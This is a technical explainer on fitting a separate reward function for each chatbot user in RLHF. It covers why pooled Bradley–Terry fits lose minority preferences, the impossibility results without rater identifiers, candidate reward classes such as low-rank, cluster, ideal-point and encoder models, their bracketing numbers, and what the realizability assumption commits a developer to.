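# Learning a separate reward function for each user: the function class and the realizability assumption

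## Why learn a separate reward function for each user

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of the chatbots' responses. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer fits a reward function to many thousands of these comparisons. This function takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses that people like more. The developer then trains the chatbot to give responses that score well. Developers usually fit one reward function for everybody. Personalised reward learning fits a separate one for each user, on the grounds that people want different things from the same prompt.

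### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The standard procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three stages. First the developer fine-tunes a language model on good answers that people wrote. Next come the comparisons. A comparison is one record of a user choosing between two responses to the same prompt, and the data take this form because choosing is much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developer fits a reward function to the comparisons. In the last stage the language model becomes a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and the developer adjusts it to maximise

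average reward of its responses − τ × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards strange responses that the reward function overrates. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) restates the known solution to this problem, in which the policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/τ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Errors in the reward therefore have an exponential effect on the policy. With τ = 1, overrating a response by 2 makes it about seven times more likely, relative to the others, than it should be.

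A score is not yet a choice, so the fitting stage needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the reward difference:

P(user prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward function. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%. A gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.135), or 88%, so the user picks the higher-scoring response 88 times in 100. The model allows for inconsistent choices, especially when two responses are close in value. Its predictions depend only on the gap. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one prompt whose two responses score 101 and 100, and another whose responses score 1 and 0. The model predicts the same 73% preference for both, so comparisons can't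 determine the overall level of a reward.

The usual way to fit a reward function is maximum likelihood, which selects the candidate that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is the candidate that maximises the sum over all comparisons of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If 88 of 100 comparisons between the same two responses favour the same one, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is ln(88/12), almost exactly 2.

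Real datasets seldom repeat a pair that often, so the fit has to generalize from one pair to others. How it does so depends on the function class, the set of functions that some setting of the parameters can produce. Liu and colleagues give the simplest example. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. The class is then every possible weighted sum, and maximum likelihood becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists. If no weighted sum can express a user's taste, more data won't help the fit recover it. Theory usually rules this out by assuming that the true reward is in the class, an assumption called realizability.

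### What pooling loses

A pooled reward model is one reward function fitted to everyone's comparisons, ignoring who made them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. One that mixes the two answers in proportion leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. The pooled reward gap between the responses is ln(51/49), or about 0.04. A population of nearly indifferent users would produce the same gap, so we can't tell from the pooled model whether users disagree or barely have a preference.

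They then turn the problem into a guessing game. A player offers one of two responses, y or y′, to a random user and scores a point if the user prefers it. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers y, and let E denote the average over users. A player who must choose before knowing the user does best by offering the overall favourite, and scores max(E z, 1 − E z) on average. A player who knows the user first can offer that user's favourite, and scores E max(z, 1 − z) on average. Knowing the user never lowers the best average score, because max(z, 1 − z) is at least z and at least 1 − z for each user, so its average is at least E z and at least 1 − E z.

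How much knowing the user raises the score depends on how users disagree. In the 51/49 case, the score rises from 0.51 to 1 if users have firm opinions, and from 0.51 to 0.88 if each user picks their own favourite 88% of the time. But if half the users choose y 90% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time, both players score 0.75, since y is the right offer for everyone. In this game, knowing the user helps only when different users prefer different options. The game also favours personalisation in one respect, because the informed player knows z exactly and no developer does.

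Pooling also favors the majority. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call the assumption behind pooling "preference uniformity" and prove that, with two groups, the pooled estimate is further from the minority's preference than from the majority's. If a share p of users choose y with probability a and the rest choose it with probability b, the pooled probability is pa + (1 − p)b. This differs from the first group's probability by (1 − p)|a − b| and from the second group's by p|a − b|. With an 80/20 split, the error for the minority is four times the error for the majority.

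Li and colleagues grant that uniformity may be reasonable for factuality and safety, and Shirali and colleagues think a single policy can be right where a shared standard of truth or safety should take priority over individual taste. That seems correct. The argument for separate reward functions concerns length, style, emphasis and other matters on which users can differ without anyone being mistaken.

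Some developers will still want one policy for all users, and the natural compromise is to maximise the average of users' rewards. Fitting a single reward function to pooled preference data does not achieve this. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the function class, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random user prefers it to a random alternative, so it reflects how many users prefer the response but largely leaves out how strongly they prefer it.

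Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information is worth so much to the minority that its average reward is high, but its Borda count is low because most users prefer other responses, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Average reward and Borda count rank responses the same way if users' deviations from the average reward are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Responses about the grant violate that condition because students differ far more over them than over ordinary advice.

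Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer showed. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In 306 of them, changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking even if everybody's preferences stayed the same.

### Why comparisons must carry a rater identifier

A better fitting method can't fix this while the comparisons are anonymous. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, nine users in ten mildly prefer the second of two responses, giving it a reward of 1 and the first 0.5. The tenth user finds the second response offensive and gives it −10, but also gives the first 0.5. The average reward is 0.5 for the first response and −0.1 for the second, so the first should rank higher. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, the second wins 56% of comparisons. It would also win 56% in a population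 where every user preferred it by a reward gap of 0.24. The correct rankings for the two populations are opposite, but the anonymous data are the same, so collecting more data doesn't help.

Their Proposition 5.1 shows more generally that no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators, if there are at least two responses and two types of user, and choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward gap, as they do under Bradley–Terry. The result is strong because learning here only requires beating chance by some fixed margin. However, the algorithm must do so for every population, and the number of comparisons it uses may depend on the average reward but not on the makeup of the population behind that average.

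One of their proofs needs almost no machinery:

1. Take any population, multiply every user's reward by a large number γ, and shrink these users to a share 1/γ of a new population.
2. Fill the rest with users who are indifferent to everything and have reward 0 throughout. The average reward has not changed.
3. As γ grows, nearly every comparison comes from an indifferent user, so the data approach pure coin flips. The algorithm must still beat chance at naming the original ranking.
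4. The same holds whichever ranking the population started with. An algorithm that sees only coin flips cannot name every possible ranking with better-than-chance probability, since those probabilities sum to at most one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that when users choose without noise, even unlimited comparisons of every pair do not always reveal the ranking by average reward. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, covered the Bradley–Terry case, showing that with only two annotators and two responses, any algorithm's error in estimating the mean reward can be arbitrarily large. Shirali and colleagues extended the impossibility result to every continuous choice model.

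These are worst-case theorems, and extra information weakens them quickly. Even knowing that two labels came from the same person helps. The two populations that both gave 56% can be told apart by asking each user about the same pair twice. If the two answers are independent given the user, 31% of users in the uniform population choose the second response both times, compared with 35% in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues use such linked labels to estimate how much users' rewards vary, then approximately correct the pooled fit for that variation.

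Another approach uses response times and needs no user identifiers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that the time people take to choose can reveal the average preference, even if each person answers only once, because people decide faster when their preferences are strong. The method assumes that all users share one threshold for making up their minds, and standard preference datasets do not yet log response times. It also recovers only the average, so a developer who wants to know what a particular user likes still has to know which comparisons are that user's.

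Barreto and colleagues ask only that each comparison carry a non-identifying user index, so a record might contain user 17, a prompt, two responses and the user's choice. Whoever collected the data already knew which user made each choice. With this index, a developer can fit a reward function for each user and serve each user separately. Shirali and colleagues point out that averaging the separate functions is also a sound way to get a single compromise policy, as long as the individual fits are feasible.

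### Too few comparisons per user

Datasets often contain few comparisons per user. PRISM, which contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, is one of the main datasets that record who made each choice. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses a split of PRISM whose held-out part has a median of 15 comparisons per user and a maximum of 32. For Community Alignment, a larger study in five countries, the median is 225, but only after the paper excludes users with fewer than 50. Xu and colleagues, who worked with real users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena, had 25 labelled comparisons for each user in training and 12 for each new user.

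A linear reward function has 4,096 weights. When a user has made fewer comparisons than that, some setting of the weights will typically reproduce every recorded choice, even if the user answered by tossing a coin. Maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, because scaling the weights up always makes the recorded choices more probable. Even a single reward gap is hard to estimate. Fifteen answers from a user whose true rate is 88% give an observed rate with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is compatible with a reward gap anywhere from roughly 1.4 to 3.

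This kind of overfitting also occurs with real data, even in models far smaller than a full separate fit for each user. Eldagla and colleagues tested LoRe, a published method that gives each user a short list of weights on features that all users share. On the Community Alignment dataset, LoRe reproduced 99.5% of the training comparisons but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, while the general-purpose reward model it started from predicted 64%. Their own method, which penalizes large weights more heavily, fitted the training data much less closely and predicted 67%. When they used their method to fit a new user's weights from five comparisons, it was about one percentage point less accurate than using the reward direction common to everyone.

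Barreto and colleagues saw something similar with simulated users. Models that had to fit a small neural network from ten comparisons did poorly. The researchers think this was probably because there were too many parameters. A model with 32 weights per user on top of shared features predicted about 70% of choices correctly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, don't train a separate reward model for each person from scratch because of the same shortage of individual data. A user's own comparisons are enough to fit a few weights, perhaps a few dozen. The rest of that user's reward function has to come from other people's comparisons, and the developer must decide beforehand what those people and this user have in common.

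## Choosing the reward class: per-user parameters and what users share

A developer decides what users have in common by restricting the parameters of their reward functions. Liu and colleagues, in their work on shared low-rank adaptation, start from a definition with almost no restrictions. There are N users. User i has a matrix of parameters Θᵢ with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, and these numbers determine that user's reward function. The matrix may not be too large: the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖Θᵢ‖, must stay below a limit B. The reward class is then the set of all lists

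(r_Θ₁, r_Θ₂, …, r_Θ_N) with ‖Θᵢ‖ ≤ B for every user i.

Each member of the class is a list of reward functions, one per user. This lets the developer constrain the functions jointly, for example by requiring all hundred to use the same ten features, which a condition on a single user's function couldn't ensure.

The limit B keeps rewards bounded, provided they change smoothly with the parameters. It also keeps the fit from increasing a consistent user's weights without bound. But if the largest reward gap that B permits on a pair of responses is 2, the class excludes any user who picks the better response more than 88% of the time. A developer who expects users to have strong preferences should set a large B.

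### Separate parameters and fixed features

With no joint rule, every user has a fully separate reward function. The class includes any combination of users' tastes, as long as the network can represent each user's taste on its own. But one user's comparisons don't help fit another user's parameters.

A simpler class fixes the description of a response and lets each user weigh it differently. If φ(x, y) is a pretrained model's list of d numbers for prompt x and response y, user i's reward is

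rᵢ(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), θᵢ⟩,

where θᵢ holds the user's d weights and the angle brackets denote the weighted sum. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, call this "naive personalization". Users may differ in how much each feature matters to them and in whether they like or dislike it.

Every user in this class is indifferent between two responses with the same feature values, even if the responses differ in other ways. Users also can't have a favourite amount of a feature. If length is a feature and no other feature varies with it, each user either always prefers longer responses or always prefers shorter ones, other things being equal. The class therefore can't represent a user who wants about 200 words.

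The features may also be the wrong ones. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary pooled reward model, then fitted separate weights on its features for each simulated user, and found that these weights predicted choices no better than the pooled model. They take this as a sign that training without user identities yields features that miss what users disagree about.

### Learned features that all users share

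The alternative is to learn the features and the users' weights together, and to allow only a few features. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analysed the linear version. Their "parties" each have a linear reward function, and the parties' parameters share an unknown low-rank structure. They wanted to combine the parties' rewards into one collective policy, but the same class serves for individual users. Park and colleagues extended it to features computed by any chosen family of functions:

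rᵢ(x, y) = ⟨ψ(φ(x, y)), wᵢ⟩.

The function ψ, which is the same for every user, turns the d fixed features into k shared features. The number k is called the rank and is much smaller than d. The user weights wᵢ are k numbers specific to user i.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this idea resembles a standard method in recommender systems. That method uses a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a reward in every cell. If the table has rank k, it is the product of a narrow table of user weights and a short table of item features, so a few known entries per user can be enough to estimate many others. For a chatbot, the items are all possible texts. Even with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a context of 2,048, the table would have 32,000^2,048 columns. *LoRe* therefore replaces the table of item features with a function that computes them from the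 text. It describes three versions: a matrix applied to the fixed features, a small neural network applied to them, and a version that also fine-tunes the earlier layers of the language model. The versions differ in what the shared features can be, but in all of them users differ only in their k weights.

This restriction means that if k users have linearly independent weights, every other user's reward function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Linearly independent means that none of the k users' weight lists is a combination of the others. Suppose k is 2, one user cares only about length and another cares only about formality. A third user may combine these tastes in any proportion, and may dislike either quality, but can't care about humour. If the first two users are both indifferent between two responses, every other user must be indifferent between them too.

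Raising k lets the class represent more users' reward functions, but users then share less. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features and too flexible a network, the model may in effect become a set of independent reward models. This is clearly possible when k = N, because each feature can be a different user's entire reward function.

The model also needs to represent the tastes that users share. Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as wᵢ = w̄ + δᵢ, where w̄ is common to the population and δᵢ is the user's departure from it. Any weights can be written this way, so the class stays the same, but the effect of penalising large weights changes. Penalising wᵢ pulls the estimate for a user with little data towards indifference, while penalising δᵢ pulls it towards the population's taste, which is usually a better guess.

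### Signed weights or non-negative shares

Park and colleagues and Barreto and colleagues allow user weights to be negative. Bose and colleagues require them to be shares, which are non-negative and sum to one. Each shared feature in LoRe is then a basis reward, and each user's reward function is a blend of these basis rewards:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢₖRₖ(x, y), with every wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and wᵢ₁ + … + wᵢₖ = 1.

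The difference matters most when k is 1. Suppose the only basis reward is response length. A user who likes long responses can have a signed weight of 1, and a user who likes short ones a weight of −1. With shares, both must have a weight of 1, so everyone has the same reward function. Non-negative weights that didn't have to sum to one could vary how strongly users prefer long responses, but they still couldn't represent the user who likes short ones.

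Eldagla and colleagues showed this with simulated users who often had opposite preferences. With one direction, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing, while signed weights predicted 89%. With two directions, LoRe could use a basis reward v and its opposite −v, and it also reached 89%. A user with shares of 75% and 25% has the reward 0.75v − 0.25v = 0.5v, and swapping the shares gives −0.5v. The blends cover every multiple of v from −v to v, and making v larger during fitting extends that range.

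More generally, shares need only one extra basis reward to match k signed directions. Because weights have a size limit, the users occupy a bounded region of k-dimensional space. A large enough triangle encloses any such region in two dimensions, a large enough tetrahedron does in three, and the corresponding shape in k dimensions has k + 1 corners. If those corners are the basis rewards, every user inside the shape is a blend of them. At a rank of 8 or 10, then, the choice between signed weights and shares has little effect on which users fit in the class.

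If users' weights are shares, which can't be negative, then whenever every basis reward ranks one response above another, so does every user. That is useful when the basis rewards agree about factual errors or safety, but a drawback when they agree only because the training users happened to have similar tastes. Signed weights let a user's reward contradict all the shared features, sometimes by accident. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted one signed direction to real users, the weight came out negative in 13 of 1,000 user fits, which reversed every prediction for those users.

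Signed weights also make individual features hard to interpret. A developer can mix the k features with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the weights without changing any reward function, so a single feature has no fixed meaning. Restricting the weights to shares rules out much of this mixing, but not all of it.

If basis rewards nearly agree, so do all their blends, and the class can represent less disagreement among users than its nominal rank suggests. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied a class in which the shares depend on the prompt, so a user can favour one basis reward for recipes and another for legal questions. A small network called a router sets the shares, and the developer personalises the model by updating the router. With ordinary training on a public preference dataset, their five basis rewards were much alike. The reward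 gaps they assigned had an average correlation of 0.59. Extra penalties that encouraged distinct basis rewards reduced the correlation to 0.01.

### Low-rank changes to a whole model

Shared features let users weigh the same description differently. A more flexible class also lets them differ in how the model computes the reward. It relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. The developer keeps the original matrix of parameters and learns a change to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices. If each user has a separate change, then

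Θᵢ = Θᵢ(start) + UᵢWᵢ,

where Uᵢ has d₁ rows and k columns, and Wᵢ has k rows and d₂ columns. The rank k here limits how complicated each user's departure from the starting model can be. It doesn't tie users to one another, because each may depart in different directions. The class leaves out users whose departure needs more than k directions.

Liu and colleagues tie users together by giving them all the same first factor:

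Θᵢ = Θᵢ(start) + UWᵢ.

When users share U, every user's change must be built from the same k columns. Suppose three users' changes each affect only one row of the parameter matrix, a different row for each user. Each change has rank 1, so separate updates can represent all three with k = 1, but a shared U needs k = 3. The class excludes any user whose change can't be built from the columns of U.

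This class contains shared linear features as a special case. If d₂ is 1 and the reward is linear, Θᵢ is a list of feature weights, and Wᵢ reduces to the k user weights of the previous class. With a larger d₂, each user has k × d₂ parameters, which can number in the thousands. In experiments on a dataset of Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues used data from the five workers who had labelled the most comparisons. The class seems better suited to a few users with many comparisons each than to a thousand users with fifteen each.

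### Clusters, ideal points and encoders

A developer can also restrict users more severely, by sorting them into a few clusters and giving each cluster one reward function:

rᵢ(x, y) = r_c(i)(x, y), where c(i) is user i's cluster.

Park and colleagues learn the clusters from the comparisons. They assign each user to the reward function that makes that user's choices most probable, so they don't need to choose demographic categories in advance. They use clusters because fine-tuning a language model for each person may be too expensive, while fine-tuning one for each cluster may not be.

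Clustering assumes that all members of a cluster have the same tastes and are equally decisive, so it leaves out anyone whose taste lies between two clusters. Blending the clusters' rewards would include some of these people, and clustering is the special case in which one weight is 100% and the rest are zero. But if one cluster likes long, formal responses and the other likes short, casual ones equally strongly, no blend of the two can represent someone who wants short, formal responses. Even negative weights don't help, because length and formality always change together.

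None of these classes directly expresses the wish for a particular amount of something. The ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, does. Each user has a favourite point in some space of responses and prefers responses closer to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, use this model for language and image models. With the sign arranged so that higher means better, one version of their reward is

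rᵢ(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(aᵢ)‖², with aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢ_K p_K.

Here f is a learned map and p₁ to p_K are prototypes (typical ideal points), all shared across users. The user's own parameters are the K shares that blend the prototypes. In an earlier version of the work, also titled *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) describe this as a low-rank model of users. They also point out that their "reward" is lower for preferred responses, which is why the formula here has an added minus sign.

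An ideal point can represent a user who prefers an intermediate length, which a weight on length alone cannot. Suppose f measures length in hundreds of words and a user's ideal is 2. Responses of 100, 200 and 400 words then have rewards of −1, 0 and −4, so the user likes 200 words best and, under the Bradley–Terry model, prefers 100 words to 400 about 95% of the time.

Ideal points are nevertheless close relatives of linear weights. If u is the user's ideal point after mapping, f(aᵢ), and f stands for f(x, y), then

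−‖f − u‖² = 2⟨f, u⟩ − ‖f‖² − ‖u‖².

The last term is the same for every response, so it has no effect on choices. The other terms are a weighted sum of the shared features in f and a term −‖f‖² that is the same for all users. This common term creates a favourite amount, and no choice of user parameters can remove it. A user can be indifferent to everything only if all responses to the same prompt are equally far from u, so the class generally excludes such a user. It also generally excludes exact opposites, meaning two users whose reward gaps are equal and opposite on every pair of responses. That would require all responses to the same prompt to be equally far from the midpoint between the two users' mapped ideal points.

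The other version of PAL removes the common term by placing every response on a sphere. The user's ideal then depends on the prompt:

rᵢ(x, y) = ⟨f(y), wᵢ₁g₁(x) + … + wᵢ_K g_K(x)⟩,

where the functions g₁ to g_K are shared prototypes. Bose and colleagues observe that this is a special case of LoRe, because each ⟨f(y), gⱼ(x)⟩ is a basis reward and the user blends K of them.

The last approach gives users no free parameters at all. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network called an encoder, which takes a user's comparisons and returns a probability distribution over short codes z. The reward function takes such a code as an additional input:

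rᵢ(x, y) = r(x, y, zᵢ), with zᵢ drawn from q(z | user i's comparisons).

During training, the encoder maps some of a user's comparisons to a distribution over codes, and the reward network uses a code drawn from it to predict the user's choices. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a common starting distribution. Because the reward network is a neural network that takes the code as input, it can represent differences between users that no weighted sum of a few features would capture. The distribution also measures the uncertainty about a user, and Poddar and colleagues use it to choose informative questions.

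Users' reward functions can differ only through their codes, so the class leaves out any user whose reward function the network can't produce from any code. Even if a suitable code exists, the encoder has to find it from the user's comparisons, and if it fails, there are no user weights to refit. Bose and colleagues report that the codes hardly changed when they gave this method more comparisons from new users.

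### How large is each class?

A larger class is more likely to contain every user's true reward function, but fitting it takes more data. Liu et al. and Park et al. measure the size of a class by its bracketing number. A bracket gives a lower and an upper limit for every user's probability of choosing one response over another, for every pair of responses. The gaps between the limits, summed over users, may not exceed a tolerance ε. A list of reward functions belongs to a bracket if all its choice probabilities fall within the limits. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets that covers the class.

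If a user's reward gap between two responses can be anywhere from −2 to 2, the choice probability lies between 12% and 88%. Covering that range takes 76 brackets, each one percentage point wide. If a second user's reward gap is unrelated to the first's, covering both users at the same width takes 76 × 76 = 5,776 brackets. If both users must have the same gap, 76 are still enough. The logarithm of the bracketing number therefore doubles when the second user adds a free parameter and does not change when the users share one.

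For this reason, the logarithm grows roughly with the number of free parameters. The table below shows the orders of the upper bounds given by Park et al. and Liu et al., along with parameter counts for two examples. Each bound is also multiplied by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The matrix example has d₁ = d₂ = 1,000, 100 users and k = 10. The feature example has d = 4,096, 1,000 users and k = 8.

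| Reward class | Order of the log bracketing number | Example | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate matrices | N × d₁ × d₂ | Matrix | 100 million |
| Separate low-rank updates | N × k × (d₁ + d₂) | Matrix | 2 million |
| Low-rank updates with a shared factor | k × (d₁ + N × d₂) | Matrix | 1.01 million |
| Linear weights on fixed features | N × d | Feature | 4.1 million |
| Linear weights on learned linear features | d × k + N × k | Feature | 40,768 |

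In the matrix example, most of the saving comes from making the updates low-rank, which reduces each user's parameters from a million to 20,000. Sharing a factor only halves that, to 10,000 per user, plus 10,000 that everyone shares. The total for 100 users is then 10,000 + 100 × 10,000 = 1.01 million.

In the feature example, sharing accounts for the whole reduction in parameters. Separate weights require 1,000 × 4,096 = 4,096,000 parameters. Shared learned features require 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 parameters, plus 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 user weights, for a total of 40,768. Bose and colleagues ran an experiment of about this size, with 1,000 simulated users who each contributed 45 comparisons. That gives 45,000 comparisons, which is slightly more than one per parameter with shared features but only about one per 91 parameters with separate weights.

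The function class is smaller still if users are grouped into C clusters and everyone in a cluster shares a reward function. With linear rewards on the same k features, C × k cluster weights and one label per user replace the users' N × k weights. There are C^N ways to assign the labels, which adds N × log C to the logarithm of the bracketing number.

These counts are less informative when the shared part is a large neural network. Barreto and colleagues train their features with a language model of 2 billion parameters, but each user has only 32 weights in their main comparison. For a nonlinear ψ, the bracketing number of the network replaces the term d × k in the table. All users' comparisons help fit the shared part, but only a user's own comparisons determine that user's weights. The size of each part therefore matters more than the total, and the guarantees for these classes treat the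 two parts separately.

Barreto and colleagues use a similar measure, the covering number. It is the smallest number of models needed so that every model in the class has nearly the same loss as one of them on every possible comparison. Their analysis also shows that personalisation isn't worthwhile when all users have the same preferences. A class that can tell users apart and also contains all the pooled models is at least as large as the pooled class, so fitting it may take more data, but in that case its best member is no better than the best pooled model.

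### Which class to choose

With a few dozen comparisons per user, signed weights on learned features are a sensible default. This choice needs few parameters per user and can represent opposite tastes. Once the features are fixed, fitting a user's weights is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. Barreto and colleagues add that a developer can include hand-made features for agreed criteria such as safety and factuality.

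Linear weights also make it easier to adapt the chatbot to each user. Since each user's reward is a weighted sum of the same k rewards, existing methods can train one language model for each shared reward and combine the models for any set of weights. Poddar and colleagues, who use an encoder, instead train a policy that takes the user's code as input.

The other classes make sense when the developer has more data per user, needs fewer policies, or has reason to expect a particular kind of disagreement.

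| Reward class | Parameters per user | Users it leaves out | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully separate parameters | d₁ × d₂ | Only those the network itself can't represent | Very long records for each user; no assumption about what users share |
| Linear weights on fixed features | d | Anyone who cares about something the features omit | Simple fitting; no shared training |
| Signed weights on learned features | k | Anyone who cares about something outside the k shared features | Few comparisons per user; opposite tastes |
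| Non-negative shares of basis rewards | k shares that sum to one | Anyone who is not a blend of the basis rewards | Readable weights; judgements common to all basis rewards hold for everyone |
| Separate low-rank updates | k × (d₁ + d₂) | Anyone whose departure from the starting model needs rank above k | Long records; users who differ in unrelated ways |
| Low-rank updates with a shared factor | k × d₂ | Anyone whose departure needs a direction outside the shared factor | Long records; differences that go beyond reweighting features |
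| Clusters | One label | Anyone between clusters | Very few comparisons per user; one policy per cluster |
| Ideal points from prototypes | K shares that sum to one | In general, users who are indifferent to everything, and exact opposites | Tastes for a particular amount, such as a medium length |
| Codes from an encoder | None | Anyone whose reward function no code produces, or whose code the encoder misses | No fitting for each new user; a measure of uncertainty |

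## What realizability assumes, and why it does not settle each user's reward

Every reward class leaves somebody out. Realizability is the assumption that none of the users in the data is among those left out. For shared learned features, Park and colleagues assume that the chosen family contains a feature function ψ*, and that each user i has weights wᵢ* with ‖wᵢ*‖ ≤ B, such that

rᵢ*(x, y) = ⟨ψ*(φ(x, y)), wᵢ*⟩ for every prompt x and response y.

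Liu and colleagues assume that parameter matrices with ‖Θᵢ‖ ≤ B can produce the list of true reward functions (r₁*, …, r_N*), where the asterisks mark true quantities. Either version of this assumption is a strong one for the developer to make.

### What the assumption commits one to

Realizability requires the pretrained model's fixed features φ to capture everything about a response that users care about, because ψ can only recombine the information in φ. If φ gives the same list of numbers to a recipe in grams and the same recipe in cups, every reward function in the class scores the two equally. The assumption then fails for a user who prefers cups because they own no kitchen scales, however flexible ψ is.

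The same k features must also serve all users. If each user's taste depends on only two features, but those two differ from user to user, a hundred users could need two hundred features. Each user's weights are also the same for every prompt. Someone who wants short recipes and long legal explanations therefore fits the class only if the features measure length in recipes separately from length in legal answers, which takes two of the k features.

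Realizability also assumes that the norm bound B is large enough for how decisive users are. If the shared features have length at most 1, B must be at least 2.3 to allow for a user who picks the better of two responses 99% of the time, and a user who picks it every time is outside the class for every finite B.

Finally, rᵢ* does not depend on time, so each user's tastes must stay fixed while the developer collects data. Suppose a user picks the longer response 88% of the time in the first fifty comparisons, then tires of long answers and picks it 12% of the time in the next fifty. Over all one hundred comparisons the user picks it half the time, so the fitted weight on length is about zero, which is wrong for both periods.

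Realizability and the assumption that links rewards to choices can each hold without the other. Park and colleagues state the link as a separate assumption, under which the probability of preferring one response is Φ(reward gap), where Φ is a known increasing function with Φ(t) + Φ(−t) = 1. The Bradley–Terry model is the case Φ = σ. A user whose reward is in the class may still pick whichever response is on the left when in a hurry, which violates the link. Another user may choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts but care about something that φ omits, so that their reward is outside the class.

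Liu and colleagues assume less about the truth than Park and colleagues do, because their large class lets every user have an unrelated parameter matrix. But their algorithm fits only changes that share a factor of rank k, so the truth may lie outside the set it searches. In the earlier example, three users' changes each affect a different row of the parameter matrix. If the matrix has a single column, their true departures from the starting model might be (3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). All three are in the large class if B is big enough. If the rank is only 2, however, the closest approximation keeps the first two users' departures and replaces the third with zero. The third user then gets the starting model's reward function, even though that user's true parameters are in the large class.

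### Error against the truth and error against the best in the class

What counts as success depends on whether the truth is in the class. Let L(r) be the average of −log(probability that r assigns to the user's actual choice) over fresh comparisons from one user. A fitted reward r̂ then has two possible errors:

- error against the truth: L(r̂) − L(r*)
- error against the best in the class: L(r̂) − min L(r), taking the minimum over all r in the class

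Theorists call the setting realizable when they assume that r* is in the class, and they then measure error against r*. In the agnostic setting, they don't assume this and measure error against the best reward in the class. If the choice model is right, no reward function has a lower L than r*, because the excess loss of any other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, which is never negative. The two errors are therefore equal when r* is in the class. When it isn't, an agnostic guarantee can hold but be of little use to the user.

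Suppose a user likes answers of about 200 words, and the function class has length as its only feature. Half the comparisons pit 100 words against 200, and half pit 200 against 300. The user picks the 200-word answer 88% of the time in both, so the true probability of picking the longer answer is 88% in the first kind and 12% in the second. A weight on length predicts the same probability for both kinds, so the best weight is zero. A learner that returns zero matches the best reward function in the class, yet it predicts 50% for every comparison. Its expected log loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 per comparison, which is 0.33 more than the true probabilities would give.

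Liu and colleagues measure error in both ways. One theorem bounds the distance between the learned shared factor and that of the best rank-k approximation of the true parameters. Another compares the resulting policy with a target policy under the user's true reward. Its bound contains terms that do not shrink with more comparisons per user, though they vanish if a shared rank-k change fits every user exactly. The best approximation here is the one closest to the true parameters, which may not be the member of the class that best predicts choices.

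A developer can easily include the true reward function by making the class large enough, but may then be unable to learn anything. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, work out exactly when learning is possible in a simple realizable setting. A single reward function marks each response as good or bad. The learner sees batches of marked responses and must then pick a good response from a new batch with high probability.

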